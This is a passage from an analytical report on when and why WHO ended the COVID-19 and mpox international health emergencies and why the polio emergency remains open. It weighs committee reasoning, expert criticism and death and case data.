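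Michael Osterholm, who directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP, doubted that the decision had much practical effect. He thought it mattered only for public perception, because most people would take the end of the emergency to mean the end of the pandemic.

The committee advised WHO to continue the emergency. According to WHO's *Statement on the fourteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2023), the committee thought the pandemic "may be approaching an inflexion point", but deaths were still high compared with other respiratory infections and too few people in poorer countries had been vaccinated. It discussed whether the emergency was needed to keep the world's attention on COVID-19, and asked WHO to propose other ways of doing so once the emergency was over.

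The Geneva Observer's *WHO's conundrum* attributed the advice partly to the all-or-nothing emergency status, which led the members to take "the safe route". In The Herald's *WHO Covid-19 decision cautious*, Chinese public health experts also called the decision cautious and approved of it, citing gaps between countries in immunity and access to medicines.

### What had changed by May

The committee next met on 4 May 2023, and this time it advised ending the emergency. The table compares the information the committee had at the two meetings. The death figures for May come from the WHO update that CIDRAP summarised the next day.

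| | 27 January 2023 | 4 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | Over 170,000 in eight weeks | Over 17,000 in a month |
| Average per week | About 21,000 | About 4,000 |
| WHO's assessment of global risk | High | High |
| Vaccine doses given worldwide | 13.1 billion | 13.3 billion |
| Health workers who had completed a first course | 89% | 89% |
| Over-60s who had completed a first course | 81% | 82% |
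| Countries' reporting to WHO | Falling | Falling |

Deaths had fallen by about 80%, by far the biggest change. Hospital and intensive-care admissions had also declined, although the committee's report gives no figures for them. In January, members had asked for better reporting on these points.

The committee also relied on high levels of immunity from vaccination, infection or both. Vaccination had hardly increased since January, so most of the new immunity must have come from infection, much of it probably from the wave in China. That wave had been the main reason to wait. Once it was over, it supported ending the emergency, both because it had probably added immunity and because it had shown that the largest population still thinly protected against Omicron could go through a wave without a more dangerous variant taking over. The circulating descendants of Omicron were no more severe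 than earlier ones.

Despite the overall improvement, reported cases and deaths had risen in WHO's South-East Asia, Eastern Mediterranean and Western Pacific regions. XBB.1.16, a newer Omicron variant, made up 5.7% of genetic sequences, up from 2% in WHO's previous report.

The committee's case for ending the emergency was weak by its own priorities of October 2022. Surveillance had deteriorated since then, vaccination figures were almost flat, and Tedros told the May meeting that access to life-saving treatment and vaccines was still unequal. But the disease had changed, and the committee was right to focus on that, because an emergency is defined in terms of the event. This suggests, though, that the October priorities were never conditions for ending the emergency, but things the committee wanted governments to do anyway.

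In 2010 the H1N1 committee waited for data from the southern hemisphere's winter, whereas the COVID-19 committee advised ending the emergency just before the southern winter began. COVID-19, as one of the experts who commented on the decision noted, had not yet settled into a winter season, so its committee would have learned less by waiting another few months.

### Counting deaths when countries stop testing

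The committee worried about missing data at every meeting from April 2022. In July 2022 it warned of an "increasing inability to interpret trends", because countries were testing far less and submitting fewer genetic sequences. WHO had no vaccination figures for the highest-priority groups in 30% of countries. In May 2023 Tedros said reporting had declined significantly, but the committee still advised ending the emergency.

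A fall in reported deaths is a good reason to end an emergency only if deaths are really falling and not just going uncounted. When the COVID-19 emergency ended, WHO had received reports of almost 7 million deaths but estimated the true toll at 20 million or more, so countries had reported about one death in three over the whole pandemic.

Less complete reporting probably explains only part of the fall in reported deaths. If countries were still reporting roughly one death in three in January 2023 but only one in six by May, the weekly reported deaths of 21,000 and 4,000 would represent about 63,000 and 24,000 actual deaths, a fall of about 60%. For actual deaths to have stayed level, reporting would have had to drop to one death in sixteen in just over three months. That is hard to believe, even with testing in decline, so the committee could be confident that the situation had improved.

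It could be much less confident about smaller or more recent changes. Reported deaths had fallen by 30% in the latest month, but a 30% drop in reporting alone could have caused that. Case numbers were even less reliable. Countries reported about 2.8 million cases in that month, while Maria Van Kerkhove, WHO's technical lead on COVID-19, said that millions of people were catching the virus every week. The variant figures were also affected by gaps in reporting, since a variant's share of the sequences depends on which countries are still sequencing.

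Governments that stop testing could unintentionally keep an emergency open indefinitely if the committee always treated missing data as a reason to continue, or bring about its end if the committee never did. The best solution is to use measures that do not depend on sick people getting tested. The committee had recommended several, including testing sewage for the virus and tracking a fixed sample of clinics, and Tedros repeated that advice when he ended the emergency. It would have been more useful to have those systems working in most countries before the decision.

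### The advice and the decision

At its last meeting the committee considered the three conditions in the definition. It concluded that the virus would keep circulating and evolving but that COVID-19 was "no longer an unusual or unexpected event". COVID-19 therefore no longer met the first condition, which was enough to put it outside the definition, and the report gives no finding on the other two. The words "unusual or unexpected" come from the Annex 2 flow chart, not the definition, which refers to an "extraordinary" event.

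Houssin gave journalists three reasons for the timing. First, the main criteria for the change had been met, with fewer deaths, more immunity and better access to tests, vaccines and treatment. Second, the emergency status had served its purpose of mobilising governments and was poorly suited to an event that had become chronic. Third, members believed that WHO could explain the change without encouraging people to relax. Only the first reason concerns whether the event still met the definition. The second resembles the Zika committee's reasoning for preferring a long-term programme.

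Houssin called the committee's advice "almost consensual" and said that two or three members had been a bit hesitant. He also listed four risks the committee had considered: a more dangerous variant might take the world by surprise, people might misread the announcement and drop their guard, the legal change might disrupt access to vaccines, and there might be a gap before new expert advice was in place.

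Tedros accepted the advice the next day, 5 May 2023. He said the virus was "here to stay" and was still killing someone every three minutes, which is about 3,400 reported deaths a week. He said the worst thing any country could do now was to dismantle its systems or tell its people that COVID-19 was nothing to worry about. He added that he would not hesitate to convene another Emergency Committee if COVID-19 "once again put our world in peril".

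Journalists asked whether the pandemic was over too. Mike Ryan, the head of WHO's emergencies programme, said WHO would never announce the end of a pandemic, and that in most cases pandemics "truly end when the next pandemic begins". A reporter from Kyodo News asked whether closing the emergency would make negotiations on a pandemic treaty less urgent. Tedros did not think so, and expected countries to agree on a treaty by May 2024. They adopted it in May 2025, though the delay may have had other causes.

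### The case that it was too early

The harshest criticism came from Mateus and Blake (2023), in *World Health Organization falsely declares end of COVID-19 public health emergency*, published by the World Socialist Web Site. They argued that the decision had "no scientific basis", that it served to justify governments that had dropped their protective measures since Omicron appeared, and that the United States had clearly influenced it. The 80% fall in reported deaths was a scientific basis, even if one disagrees with the conclusion. The claim that the WHO was following governments is harder to dismiss, because several scientists who do not share the site's politics made a similar point.

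Benjamin Neuman, a virologist at Texas A&M University, called the announcement "more a white flag than a cause for celebration" in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to WHO*, a collection of same-day comments. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, said the decision had as much to do with "politics and gut instinct" as with data, and that WHO was doing what most countries had already done. He added that Britain had largely stopped counting infections.

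Others had more specific worries:

- Stephen Griffin, a virologist at the University of Leeds, said that thousands of people were dying every week, that immunity was waning and that many poorer countries had yet to complete a first course of vaccination on any scale.
- Susan Michie, a psychologist at University College London, said that with no global effort to reduce infections, there was none to prevent damaging new variants either.
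- Eleanor Murray, an epidemiologist at Boston University, objected to the loss of testing and tracking.
- Indian health experts thought the announcement hasty because cases were rising in India and many people had long COVID, the symptoms that can last for months or years after infection. Menon (2023) reported their views from Mumbai.

Murray's test for when a pandemic has become an ordinary disease was whether experts could predict the next month or year with reasonable reliability. In Boston University's *COVID-19 Is No Longer an Official Emergency. Is That the Right Call?*, she said that the previous year's surges had come when expected but that their relative size was somewhat surprising. Her test can be checked, because forecasters can publish predictions and compare them with what happens. WHO's test of whether an event is "unusual or unexpected" is similar but vaguer.

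The usual reply to the objection that people were still dying is that emergency status does not measure how much harm a disease does. Thomas House, a statistician at the University of Manchester, noted that malaria, tuberculosis and HIV had never been international emergencies. This is a good legal argument, but it is less comforting for people whose governments had stopped paying attention. Griffin's main complaint was that several governments, including the British one, were moving to long-term plans that fell short of WHO's advice.

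WHO answered concerns about access by saying that its arrangements for supplying vaccines would outlast the emergency. Seth Berkley, the head of the vaccine fund Gavi, said that about three in ten older adults in lower-income countries had still not had two doses. But they had gone without during more than three years of emergency, and nobody had explained well how a fourth year would get vaccines to them. In Scientific American's *World COVID Emergency Status Is Over, but Dangerous Threat Remains*, the South African epidemiologist Salim Abdool Karim thought the decision reasonable and pragmatic but worried about the supply of money, tests, vaccines and treatment.

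The surveillance objection has the same weakness. Governments had been cutting testing since at least April 2022, while the emergency was in force, so the emergency had not protected the data. Ending it might still have made matters worse by giving health ministries a reason to cut further.

### The case that it was too late

Few commentators said outright that WHO had waited too long. The clearest was Salvador Peiró, a Spanish epidemiologist, who said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reactions* (2023) that, judged by transmission, WHO could have ended the emergency "long ago". He thought the effects on vaccine distribution had probably delayed the decision, and that this was reasonable. Pedro Gullón, an epidemiologist at the University of Alcalá, agreed that COVID-19 no longer had the characteristics that led to the declaration. He suggested that WHO might have delayed because some vaccine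 and medicine contracts tied prices to the emergency. The committee's published reports do not mention prices, so his explanation is a guess.

Paul Hunter, a professor of medicine at the University of East Anglia, argued that when immunity to a highly infectious virus is short-lived, the number of infections comes to depend mainly on how fast people lose their immunity. Measures to slow the spread, and international cooperation to support them, then achieve less. On this view, the third condition in the definition, a potential need for a coordinated international response, had been weakening for some time. Hunter thought the WHO was right to end the emergency when it did, and called the choice of date partly subjective.

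Kit Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath, disagreed about the third condition. He accepted that COVID-19 was no longer extraordinary but had "no doubt" that countries still needed to cooperate, for example in sharing vaccines fairly. The two positions concern different kinds of cooperation, slowing a virus that is already everywhere and sharing out vaccines, and the Regulations do not specify which one counts. Since one failed condition is enough to end an emergency, Yates's view still implies that this one should end.

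The other argument against delay is that long emergencies are themselves harmful. House said that each emergency has less impact if emergencies never end. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, wrote the day before the announcement that "chronic states of emergency" did serious political and social harm (quoted in Fletcher, 2023, *BREAKING! WHO Declares End to COVID-19 Global Health Emergency*). He also said that countries should now respond through resilient health systems, as they do to AIDS and tuberculosis (O'Neill Institute, 2023). Neither House nor Gostin said that WHO had already waited too long.

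October 2022 is the best date for an earlier ending, because deaths were low, immunity was high and most governments had lifted their restrictions. If Tedros had ended the emergency then, the wave in China would have followed about two months later and reported deaths would have doubled. He would have faced demands to declare a new emergency or explain why not. The committee was right to be cautious about the winter, although it had not predicted that China would drop its controls.

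The same wave also weakens the case for keeping the emergency open, which probably did more to spare WHO embarrassment than to save lives. WHO's highest level of alert was in force throughout December and January, but it did little to prepare China for the exit or to persuade other governments to bring back their restrictions. Some imposed new testing and vaccination requirements on travellers, a kind of measure WHO had spent three years discouraging.

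WHO could have convened the committee in March, when the wave in China had passed, but waiting a few more weeks gave the members more time to prepare and did little harm.

### Governments that ended their own emergencies

Most governments eased their COVID-19 measures before WHO ended the international emergency. Brazil ended its national emergency in 2022. Hong Kong's leader, John Lee, launched a tourism campaign with 700,000 free airline tickets within days of WHO's January 2023 decision to continue the emergency, and promised that visitors would not have to isolate or quarantine. Japan and China, among the most cautious countries, had lifted their travel and emergency decrees by May, according to Fletcher.

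The United States ended its emergency measures closest to WHO's date. It ended its national emergency in April 2023 and let a separate public health emergency expire on 11 May, six days after Tedros's announcement. The timing does little to support the claim that WHO followed the United States. The committee had been working towards ending WHO's emergency since January 2022, and it advised continuing that emergency in January 2023, when the United States was already planning to end its own.

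The end of the American emergency had more direct effects than the end of WHO's. Many people would lose free tests, vaccines and medicines, and it lifted most federal vaccine mandates for groups such as health workers. Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist at Brown University, warned against confusing the two decisions. She thought WHO's would change little in practice because governments had lost interest long before.

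Murray mainly criticized how the United States ended its emergency. After a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina, she said, the emergency response gives way to a recovery plan that rehouses and compensates people. She asked where the equivalent plan was for COVID-19. WHO had published its own transition plan that week, but only governments could pay for the tests, treatment and support that people were losing.

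Comparing national death rates would probably not show who chose the best date, because the dates when emergencies legally ended do not match the changes in policy. Britain had stopped most testing well before WHO's announcement. Spain's health services were already following their own plans, and Gullón and Óscar Zurriaga, then the outgoing president of the Spanish Society of Epidemiology, both expected the announcement to make little or no difference to those services.

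### What happened after May 2023

Tedros had promised to declare another emergency if needed, but by November 2026 he had not declared a second one for COVID-19. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, had hoped that the Chinese wave would be the last event of its size. He said there would surely be more variants, but that their waves had become less explosive. The absence of a new emergency fits that forecast but does not prove that the disease stayed mild, because a Director-General who has ended an emergency has reasons not to reopen it.

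People continued to die of COVID-19 after the emergency ended. About 20,000 died in the United States between the start of October 2023 and early 2024, along with tens of thousands elsewhere, according to Raw Story's *'Emergency' or not, Covid is still killing people*. Spread over three to five months, the American figure comes to between 900 and 1,500 deaths a week, compared with just over 1,000 a week when the emergency ended. The later period included most of a winter, so the death rate had at best fallen slightly, and it had not surged.

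Those figures give some support both to the critics' warning that ending the emergency would not make the disease go away and to the committee's judgement that COVID-19 had become a persistent problem that no longer produced shocks. But they come from one rich country with plenty of vaccine, so they are a poor guide to countries where many older people had not had two doses and where health ministries recorded few COVID-19 deaths even at the height of the pandemic.

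The decision can also be judged against the four risks that Houssin listed. No variant has led to a new emergency, and vaccines that WHO had cleared remained available. The gap in expert advice lasted only five days, from 4 August 2023, when the temporary recommendations that Tedros had issued in May expired, to 9 August, when he issued the standing ones. The risk that people would misread the announcement is the hardest to assess. Many Americans already believed the pandemic was over, and officials had been telling them so for more than a year, according to Murray.

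There is even less evidence for the claim that a long emergency weakens the next one. The later Ebola emergency in Congo has been short of money, but Tedros was already asking others to take on more of the burden in 2019, before COVID-19 appeared. Clare Wenham, a global health expert at the London School of Economics, said on the day of the announcement that nobody has robust evidence of what declaring an emergency achieves, and that her team had sought funding for years to study this. Without that evidence, nobody can say with much confidence what good or harm ending one earlier would have done.

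## How the mpox emergency was ended twice

Six days after ending the COVID-19 emergency, Tedros ended the first emergency for mpox, a viral disease that spreads through close contact and causes fever, muscle aches and boil-like sores. He had declared it on 23 July 2022 against the majority view of his committee. On 14 August 2024, fifteen months after ending it, he declared a second mpox emergency, which he ended on 5 September 2025. The second emergency does not by itself prove that WHO ended the first too soon in 2023, because the two mostly involved different strains in different places.

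### Two epidemics at once

The mpox virus has two main branches, called clades. Clade I, from Central Africa, causes more severe illness than clade II and has a fatality rate as high as 10%, according to the O'Neill Institute (2024). The 2022 emergency began because clade IIb, a strain of the milder branch, spread to more than 100 countries, mainly among men who have sex with men.

Congo had a separate epidemic of clade I. According to *Emergence of Clade Ib Monkeypox Virus*, Cameroon was the only country with endemic clade I to report clade IIb cases during the global outbreak, although testing in these countries was limited. Most Congolese patients with the older form of clade I, called clade Ia, had historically been children under 15, and researchers thought that many of them caught the virus from animals.

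In September 2023, four months after the first emergency ended, researchers described a new strain, clade Ib, in Kamituga, a mining city in the eastern Congolese province of South Kivu. It was spreading through sexual contact, according to *Clade Ib Mpox in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC)*.

The first emergency covered the "multi-country outbreak" of mpox. At the meeting where the committee advised ending it, members also discussed the African countries where the disease was endemic. The advice applied to those countries too, so the May 2023 decision to end the emergency covered Congo.

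### May 2023: cases had fallen almost everywhere that was counting

The committee met on 10 May 2023, with 11 of its 15 members present. Countries had reported almost 90% fewer cases in the previous three months than in the three months before that, and the illness had not become more severe. Untreated HIV and weakened immunity were still the main factors in deaths. Some people at the meeting worried about large social gatherings planned among high-risk groups, but similar events in the past year had not caused a spike. Precision Vaccinations' *Mpox Emergency Officially Ends* (2023) put the worldwide total at about 87,000 confirmed cases, including 30,395 in the United States, where 42 people had died.

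Countries had reported 264 cases and 10 deaths since 27 April, and the weekly count had risen by 64%, partly because of outbreaks in China, Japan and South Korea, according to CIDRAP's *WHO declares end to mpox public health emergency*. Because there were so few cases, a handful of local outbreaks was enough to produce a rise that large.

The committee's list of reservations was unusually long. Members did not know how the virus was spreading in some countries, or how long immunity lasted after vaccination or infection. Some fully vaccinated people had caught mpox, and some patients had caught it twice. Many poorer countries lacked vaccines, medicines and tests, and people in Africa kept catching the virus from animals. But the committee described these as long-term challenges that a sustained programme could address better than an emergency, much as the Zika committee had argued in 2016.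 It also asked for vigilance about any "new, significant event" that might require WHO to reconsider.

Nobody at the meeting had reliable data on the epidemic in Congo. WHO's African office reported more than 1,500 confirmed cases in 13 countries since January 2022, mostly in Nigeria and Congo, but said the data were uneven in quality. The next day WHO said African reporting was too incomplete to show a trend. Japan, Nigeria and the United Kingdom briefed the committee, but Congo did not.

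Congo's health ministry counted almost 15,000 suspected cases in 2023, meaning people with mpox symptoms, whether or not a laboratory had tested them. If they fell ill at an even rate through the year, about 5,000 were ill by the day of the meeting or had been earlier that year. That is more than three times the confirmed cases that WHO's African office had recorded across the whole region in 16 months.

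At least one member, the Nigerian infectious-disease physician Dimie Ogoina, disagreed with the advice. The newsletter Pandemic Watch, summarising an article in Nature, reported that he voted against ending the emergency, but the committee does not hold formal votes, so he presumably spoke against it. He expected the disease to be neglected in Africa, as it had been before 2022.

### August 2024: a new emergency for a different outbreak

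The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, was the first body to raise the alarm in 2024. On 13 August it declared mpox a "public health emergency of continental security", using for the first time a power set out in its revised statutes of 2022. According to Think Global Health, its director general, Jean Kaseya, said the declaration would enable Africa to lead its own response and encourage international solidarity. He wanted to avoid a repeat of COVID-19, when richer countries put their own vaccine supply first.

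WHO's new committee met the next day, and Tedros declared an international emergency on its advice. WHO's *First meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2024) defined the event as the upsurge of mpox in Congo and "a growing number of countries in Africa". By then, clade Ib had reached Kenya, Uganda, Burundi and Rwanda, none of which had reported mpox before. Ogoina chaired this committee, and Jean-Marie Okwo-Bele, who had chaired the 2023 meeting, was an ordinary member.

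The Regulations have no procedure for reopening an emergency, so this was legally a new one. In 2024, African countries reported 80,276 suspected cases and 1,340 deaths, according to Africa CDC's *Lifting of Mpox As a Public Health Emergency of Continental Security (Phecs)* (2026). That was more than five times the cases and about twice the deaths of 2023, and Congo accounted for 96% of the cases. Improved reporting may explain part of the increase, but it does not explain the disease's spread to four new countries.

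### Was the 2023 ending premature?

The 2022 mpox epidemic was still running when WHO ended the first emergency, but that does not show that ending it was a mistake. The criticism that WHO overlooked Africa because cases elsewhere had fallen is more serious and partly true.

Clade IIb kept spreading. In September 2024, WHO's *Mpox Multi-country external situation report n. 37* (2024) described its outbreak as ongoing in most affected countries outside Africa. Australia had a growing outbreak that autumn and reported the most cases of any country outside Africa, according to WHO's *Multi-country outbreak of mpox, External situation report #41* (2024).

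But case numbers were small compared with 2022. Worldwide cases since January 2022 totaled about 103,000 by September 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Festering troubles* (2024). This implies roughly 1,000 confirmed cases a month after the first emergency ended, some of them in Africa. The United States recorded 600 cases on a single day in August 2022, and by April 2023 it was averaging one a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A year after outbreak, Africa waits for its share of mpox vaccines* (2023). Rich countries had a vaccine that was about 86% effective after two doses, and they could manage a disease at this level without an international emergency declaration. WHO has not needed a new emergency for clade IIb.

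The criticism about Africa is harder to answer. Much of the committee's report is about Africa, but its reasons for ending the emergency were the decline in global spread and the gains in "many countries". Those gains were mostly in places that had vaccines and tests. The committee had no trend on which to base a decision for countries with neither.

The best defence of ending the emergency in May 2023 is that clade I had been endemic in Central Africa for decades and countries were reporting it only where it was already established. A steady local problem does not meet the definition of an international emergency. Rosamund Lewis, WHO's technical lead on mpox, took roughly this view when she said that African countries "were dealing with mpox long before this outbreak began" (AFP, *WHO declares mpox no longer a global health emergency*, 2023). But suspected cases and deaths in Congo had been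 rising considerably since 2022, and WHO's data were too poor to show how fast.

### Did vaccines and money for Africa dry up?

There was very little mpox funding to lose when the first emergency ended. That day, Mike Ryan said that WHO had received "not one dollar" from donors for its mpox response, and he suggested that prejudice might be the reason. The committee had noted that countries had brought the outbreak under control largely without outside funding, and warned that long-term control was unlikely unless funding came.

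Vaccines followed the same pattern. Health Policy Watch's *Mpox Is the World Failing the Next Pandemic Preparedness Litmus Test* reported that almost none had reached Nigeria, Congo or other affected countries in West Africa. In a discussion written up by IDS, a British development research institute, panellists said that Nigeria had no vaccines outside research settings. Congo received its first batch, 99,000 doses from the European Union, on 5 September 2024, almost 16 months after the first emergency ended. Congolese officials thought they needed 3 million.

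The emergency lasted more than nine months but brought African countries almost nothing, so ending it did them little harm. Keeping it open for another year would probably not have changed this unless WHO had also persuaded donors to treat Congo as the centre of the problem.

In the second emergency, governments, foundations and international organisations pledged $1.1 billion for mpox by August 2025, according to WBHM's *Whatever happened to mpox?*, although critics still called the response dangerously inadequate. Congo's first vaccines arrived three weeks after the declaration. The emergency status may not fully explain this response, because donors were also reacting to a new strain, a steep rise in cases and the appeal from Africa CDC. The status alone was not enough to attract money, since the first emergency had the same status and raised almost nothing for Africa.

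WHO is more open to criticism for being slow to declare a second emergency than for ending the first one early. The committee had asked it to watch for a significant new event, and a new strain that spread between adults through sex was such an event. But Tedros did not convene another committee until eleven months after researchers described the strain. In the first half of 2024, Congo reported more than 15,000 suspected cases, as many as in all of 2023.

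If the first emergency had still been open, a committee would probably have considered clade Ib by the end of 2023, when the emergency's recommendations came up for regular renewal. The loss of that review is the most plausible harm from the 2023 ending. Tedros could still have called a meeting without an open emergency, but the standing recommendations issued in August 2023 had not prompted one. In his defence, the case for international spread became much stronger when the new strain crossed Congo's borders. But a risk of spread would have been enough, and a sexually transmitted virus could easily spread abroad from a mining city full of migrant workers.

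### September 2025: the hardest-hit countries improved

In June 2025 the second committee unanimously advised Tedros to keep the emergency open, according to WHO's *Fourth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025). On 4 September the committee advised him to end the emergency, and he did so the next day.

Weekly confirmed cases in Africa fell from a peak of 1,620 in May to 491 in one week of September, according to Bernama, the Malaysian news agency. Tedros cited sustained declines in cases and deaths in Congo, Burundi, Sierra Leone and Uganda (WHO, 2025). He added that experts now better understood how the virus spread and who was most at risk of severe illness, and that the most affected countries had built a lasting capacity to respond.

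*WHO Ends International Emergency Declaration for Mpox* (Fletcher, 2025) reported the figures Ogoina gave at the same press conference. In the parts of Congo where mpox is endemic, the fatality rate had dropped from 3.6% to about 1% in a year. Countries were testing around 60% of suspected cases, up from 30%, although he called this "still very suboptimal".

The rise in testing makes the fall in confirmed cases more believable. When laboratories test a larger share of patients and still confirm fewer cases, the disease is very probably declining. The fall in the fatality rate is weaker evidence, because finding more mild cases lowers the rate even if the same number of people die. Africa CDC's totals can be used to check this. The second column below is the running total that Bernama reported in September 2025 minus Africa CDC's 2024 figures.

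| Africa | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | 80,276 | about 111,300 |
| Deaths | 1,340 | about 660 |
| Deaths per month | about 112 | about 75 |
| Deaths per 100 cases | 1.7 | 0.6 |

Deaths per month, the more important measure, fell by about a third. Deaths per 100 cases fell by almost two-thirds, but much of that drop came from an increase in reported cases.

The table also shows that WHO ended the emergency in a year with more reported cases than the year in which it declared it. Countries worldwide reported 3,135 confirmed cases in September 2025, according to Obinna (2025), compared with 2,763 in September 2024, which was then the highest monthly figure since November 2022. Better testing probably explains the increase. The committee was judging the direction of the epidemic and countries' ability to cope with it, and by those standards September 2025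 was clearly better.

In Congo, the epidemic was shrinking but still large. *The multifaceted mpox outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* reports more than 131,000 suspected cases and 32,819 laboratory-confirmed cases between January 2024 and August 2025. Clade Ib had reached 13 provinces, and a lineage of clade Ia was spreading in Kinshasa. Cases were moving from the traditional hotspots towards the central provinces. Congo was testing 54% of suspected cases but struggling to get samples to laboratories. On the day the committee met, the government declared an Ebola outbreak in Kasai province, which would need the same health workers.

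Tedros acknowledged that surveillance was still patchy and that a lack of money was straining the response. Donors had pledged nearly 6 million vaccine doses and delivered more than 3 million, but health workers had given just under 1 million.

This ending was better founded than the one in 2023. The situation had improved in the countries that had prompted the emergency, and the committee had figures for them. Its chair had also been among those who opposed the earlier ending because of the situation in Africa.

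### Africa CDC kept its emergency open

Africa CDC's Emergency Consultative Group met on 2 September 2025 and unanimously recommended keeping the continental emergency, according to Africa CDC (2025). WHO's advisers met two days later and reached the opposite conclusion. Africa CDC announced its group's recommendation on 4 September, the day before Tedros ended the international emergency.

The group accepted that the epidemic was declining. By its own figures, weekly confirmed cases had fallen by 52% between roughly May and July. But it thought the trend was not yet stable:

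- cases were surging in Ghana, Liberia, Kenya, Zambia and Tanzania
- the virus had newly appeared in Malawi, Ethiopia, Senegal, Togo, The Gambia and Mozambique
- more than 1% of patients were dying in several countries, compared with 0.5% across the continent
- many badly affected countries had not approved a vaccine for children under 12
- the withdrawal of foreign programmes such as PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, had left people with HIV at greater risk

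Reports on Ghana support the point about stability. On 4 September, Yap Boum, who helped run Africa CDC's mpox response, described a significant drop in cases there (CIDRAP's *WHO winds down mpox public health emergency*). A week later, Africa CDC listed Ghana among the countries where cases were rising (CIDRAP's *Hot spots shift in Africa's mpox battle as cholera activity spikes*).

The group also wanted to keep the emergency status to preserve political will, raise money and keep countries on high alert. It warned that ending the emergency early could cause complacency and a loss of funding. WHO's COVID-19 committee had reasoned in much the same way. The weakness in both cases is that the argument could be made against ending an emergency at any time.

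### Different verdicts on the same data

Geography explains less of the split between WHO and Africa CDC than it seems to. The international emergency of 2024 was about an upsurge in Africa, and both groups of advisers were looking at nearly the same countries. WHO does judge the risk to the whole world, while Africa CDC looks after one continent, so a disease could stop being exceptional for the world while remaining so for Africa.

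The more important difference was in how the two agencies weighed the evidence. WHO emphasised the four countries where the decline was clearest and was prepared to act on a trend of about three months. Africa CDC emphasised the places where the virus was newly arriving or cases were rising, and it wanted a longer trend. Because the criteria set no numbers, the agencies could disagree about whether a 52% fall was enough without either being wrong about the facts.

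Governments and donors received opposite messages on consecutive days, and a finance ministry that wanted to cut its mpox budget could cite the one it preferred. The response itself was probably affected less, because WHO and Africa CDC ran it through a joint team with one plan and one budget. Tedros mentioned Africa CDC's decision in his own announcement and did not criticise it.

The disagreement also had a benefit. Mpox went from being both an international and a continental emergency to being only a continental one, and then to neither. This is close to the gradual step-down that the Regulations do not provide, and the consultative group asked for a tiered alert system. The drawback is that nobody planned the order. If Africa CDC had ended its emergency first, there would still have been an international emergency over an African epidemic that Africa's own agency considered over.

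Africa CDC ended its emergency on 22 January 2026, 139 days after WHO. Confirmed cases had fallen by 60% between the peak in early 2025 and the end of the year, and suspected cases by 40%. The death rate among suspected cases had dropped from 2.6% to 0.6%. The agency also said that transmission in several countries increasingly looked endemic, according to *Mpox No Longer a Public Health Emergency in Africa* (Gwarisa, 2026). But only eight of 32 countries had reported in the third week of January, so the drop in confirmed cases from 122 to 74 since the first week is weak evidence of a decline. The advisers had treated weak surveillance as a reason for caution in September, but it did not keep the emergency in place in January.

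WHO's forecast held up reasonably well over those 139 days. Clade Ib was still spreading in the community in 11 African countries in late November, and Namibia had reported its first cases (WHO (2025)), but the continent-wide decline continued. By January, Africa CDC counted more than 5 million vaccine doses deployed in 16 countries, up from the 3 million delivered to 12 countries when WHO ended its emergency. The continental emergency, which was still in force during those months, may have helped. Because the two agencies shared a response, there is no way to tell how much difference the extra 139 days made.

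## Why the polio emergency has stayed open since 2014

The polio emergency has stayed open because WHO and its partners are trying to eliminate the virus altogether, whereas both mpox emergencies ended once cases had fallen far enough for Tedros to believe that countries could manage the rest. Margaret Chan declared the polio emergency on 5 May 2014, and its Emergency Committee had met 46 times by the end of September 2026. Wild poliovirus, the natural form of the virus, caused 52 known cases of paralysis in 2025, all in Afghanistan and Pakistan. By comparison, COVID-19 was killing almost 500 people a day when Tedros ended that emergency.

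### Why Chan declared it

Poliovirus mainly infects young children and spreads through contaminated water, food and hands. About one infection in 200 causes permanent paralysis, so most people who carry the virus across a border do not know they have it. A vaccination campaign that began in 1988 had cleared it from most of the world by 2014. But in the first months of that year, when polio normally spreads least, the virus spread from Pakistan to Afghanistan, from Syria to Iraq and from Cameroon to Equatorial Guinea. The committee feared that more international spread could wreck the campaign.

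Chan issued temporary recommendations with the declaration and asked the committee to reassess the situation every three months, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. (The Initiative is a partnership that includes WHO and runs the eradication campaign.) Polio was already rare, and a few hundred cases a year would hardly have counted as extraordinary if nobody had been trying to eradicate it. The goal of eradication was therefore much of the justification for the emergency, and it now makes the emergency hard to close.

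### What the recommendations ask of countries

The strictest advice goes to countries with wild virus, or with vaccine-derived strains of types 1 and 3. (Poliovirus has three types, and a vaccine against one does not protect against the others.) WHO's *Statement of the forty fourth meeting of the polio IHR emergency committee* (2026) advises these countries to declare polio a national public health emergency, at the level of head of state or government. They should also:

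- vaccinate all residents, and visitors staying more than four weeks, between four weeks and twelve months before they travel abroad
- give people who must leave at short notice a dose by the time they depart
- record the dose on an international vaccination certificate
- stop residents without proof of vaccination from leaving, whether by road, air or sea

The rules cover adults because adults can carry the virus without falling ill. They apply at departure, so the burden falls on the infected country and other countries do not have to check arrivals.

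Countries with vaccine-derived type 2, by far the most common strain, get milder advice. If the virus is spreading locally, WHO advises them to encourage travellers to have a dose of the injected vaccine, but does not ask them to turn anyone back. The January 2026 lists cover 30 countries and territories (Vax Before Travel, *30 Countries At-Risk For Poliovirus Transmission*, 2026).

The advice can look odd in unusual cases. In October 2025, routine sampling twice found wild poliovirus in Hamburg's sewage, closely related to virus found in Kandahar, Afghanistan, that August. Germany had no wild polio cases, but it joined Afghanistan and Pakistan in the strictest group. On a literal reading of the advice, the chancellor should have declared a national emergency, and border officers should have stopped any resident who could not show a polio certificate. The committee acknowledged the following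 January that countries had not consistently followed its advice to declare national emergencies.

Each country has a fairly precise route out of the emergency measures. It can drop them after six months without a new infection if it can document high-quality vaccination in all its infected and high-risk areas. Otherwise it waits until 12 months after the last case or positive sample, plus one month for laboratory work and reporting. It then spends another 12 months on a watch list. Countries do use this route. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Five African countries end polio outbreaks* (2026) announced in August that five countries had stopped the virus spreading. The status of 21 countries and territories changed at the September meeting, according to *Polio* (2026) from the British travel-health service TravelHealthPro. The January statement sets out no equivalent test for ending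 the emergency as a whole.

### Renewals that arrive late

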